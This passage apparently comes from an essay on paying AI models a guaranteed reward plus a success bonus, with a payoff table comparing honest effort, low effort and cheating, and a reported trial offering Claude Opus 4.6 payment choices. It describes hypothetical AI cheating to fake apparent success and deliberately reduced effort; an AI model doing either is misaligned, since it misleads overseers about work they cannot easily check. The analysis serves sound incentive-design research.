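The commercial worry is that a contented AI may try less hard. It might give up after a program fails its tests for the tenth time, because little reward would depend on success. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of completing a task honestly with little effort and a 40 percent chance with full effort, and that it treats the extra effort as a cost of 0.05. It can also cheat without effort, which works 90 percent of the time and loses it everything if someone catches it. Its average payoffs are:

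| Reward | Honest, little effort | Honest, full effort | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for apparent success | 0.20 | 0.35 | **0.90** |
| 1 guaranteed, plus 0.1 for apparent success | **1.02** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 guaranteed, plus 0.3 for apparent success | 1.06 | 1.07 | **1.17** |

With an ordinary reward, the AI cheats, while a guaranteed reward with a small bonus makes it honest but lazy. A bonus large enough to make full effort worthwhile also makes cheating worthwhile. In this example, no bonus prevents both cheating and laziness unless the developer gets better at catching cheating. If cheating worked only 70 percent of the time, the payoff from cheating in the last row would fall to 0.91, and working hard and honestly would be the AI's best option.

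Real AIs may not weigh effort this way. Commenters on a draft of one such proposal disagreed about whether it would make AIs less useful. Some had trouble seeing why it would, while others were nearly certain that the loss of usefulness would make the idea fail. The proposal suggests that developers test for this loss before using the method widely. A small amount of further training might restore the lost effort. Finding out what an AI wants could be the harder problem. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of payments, it mostly denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 if it completed the task.

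A developer who tried this would have the same problem as the employer who can measure speed but not carefulness. Any loss of effort would show up in ordinary performance tests, while the main benefit would be fewer hidden flaws in work that people can't easily check.
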